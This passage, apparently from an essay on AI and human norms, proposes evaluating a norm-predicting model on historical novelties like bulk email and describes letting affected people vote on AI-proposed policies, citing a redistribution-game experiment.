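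Researchers could test a norm model on situations that were once new. Before email, for example, nobody could send the same letter to a million strangers at almost no cost. Researchers could train a model only on text from before email, taking care to exclude later commentary, then ask it about bulk email and compare its answer with the norms that people later adopted. Success would show that the model can predict how people extend their norms, but not that the extension was the only reasonable one.

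When even history offers no useful precedent, the people affected could judge the results. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a small economic game and voted on ways of redistributing money. An AI system trained on simulated votes found a policy that won a majority among new participants. A hospital group could similarly try several limits on robot calls for a month each, then hold a vote. The result would depend on who could vote, since pharmacists alone might well choose a limit of zero.
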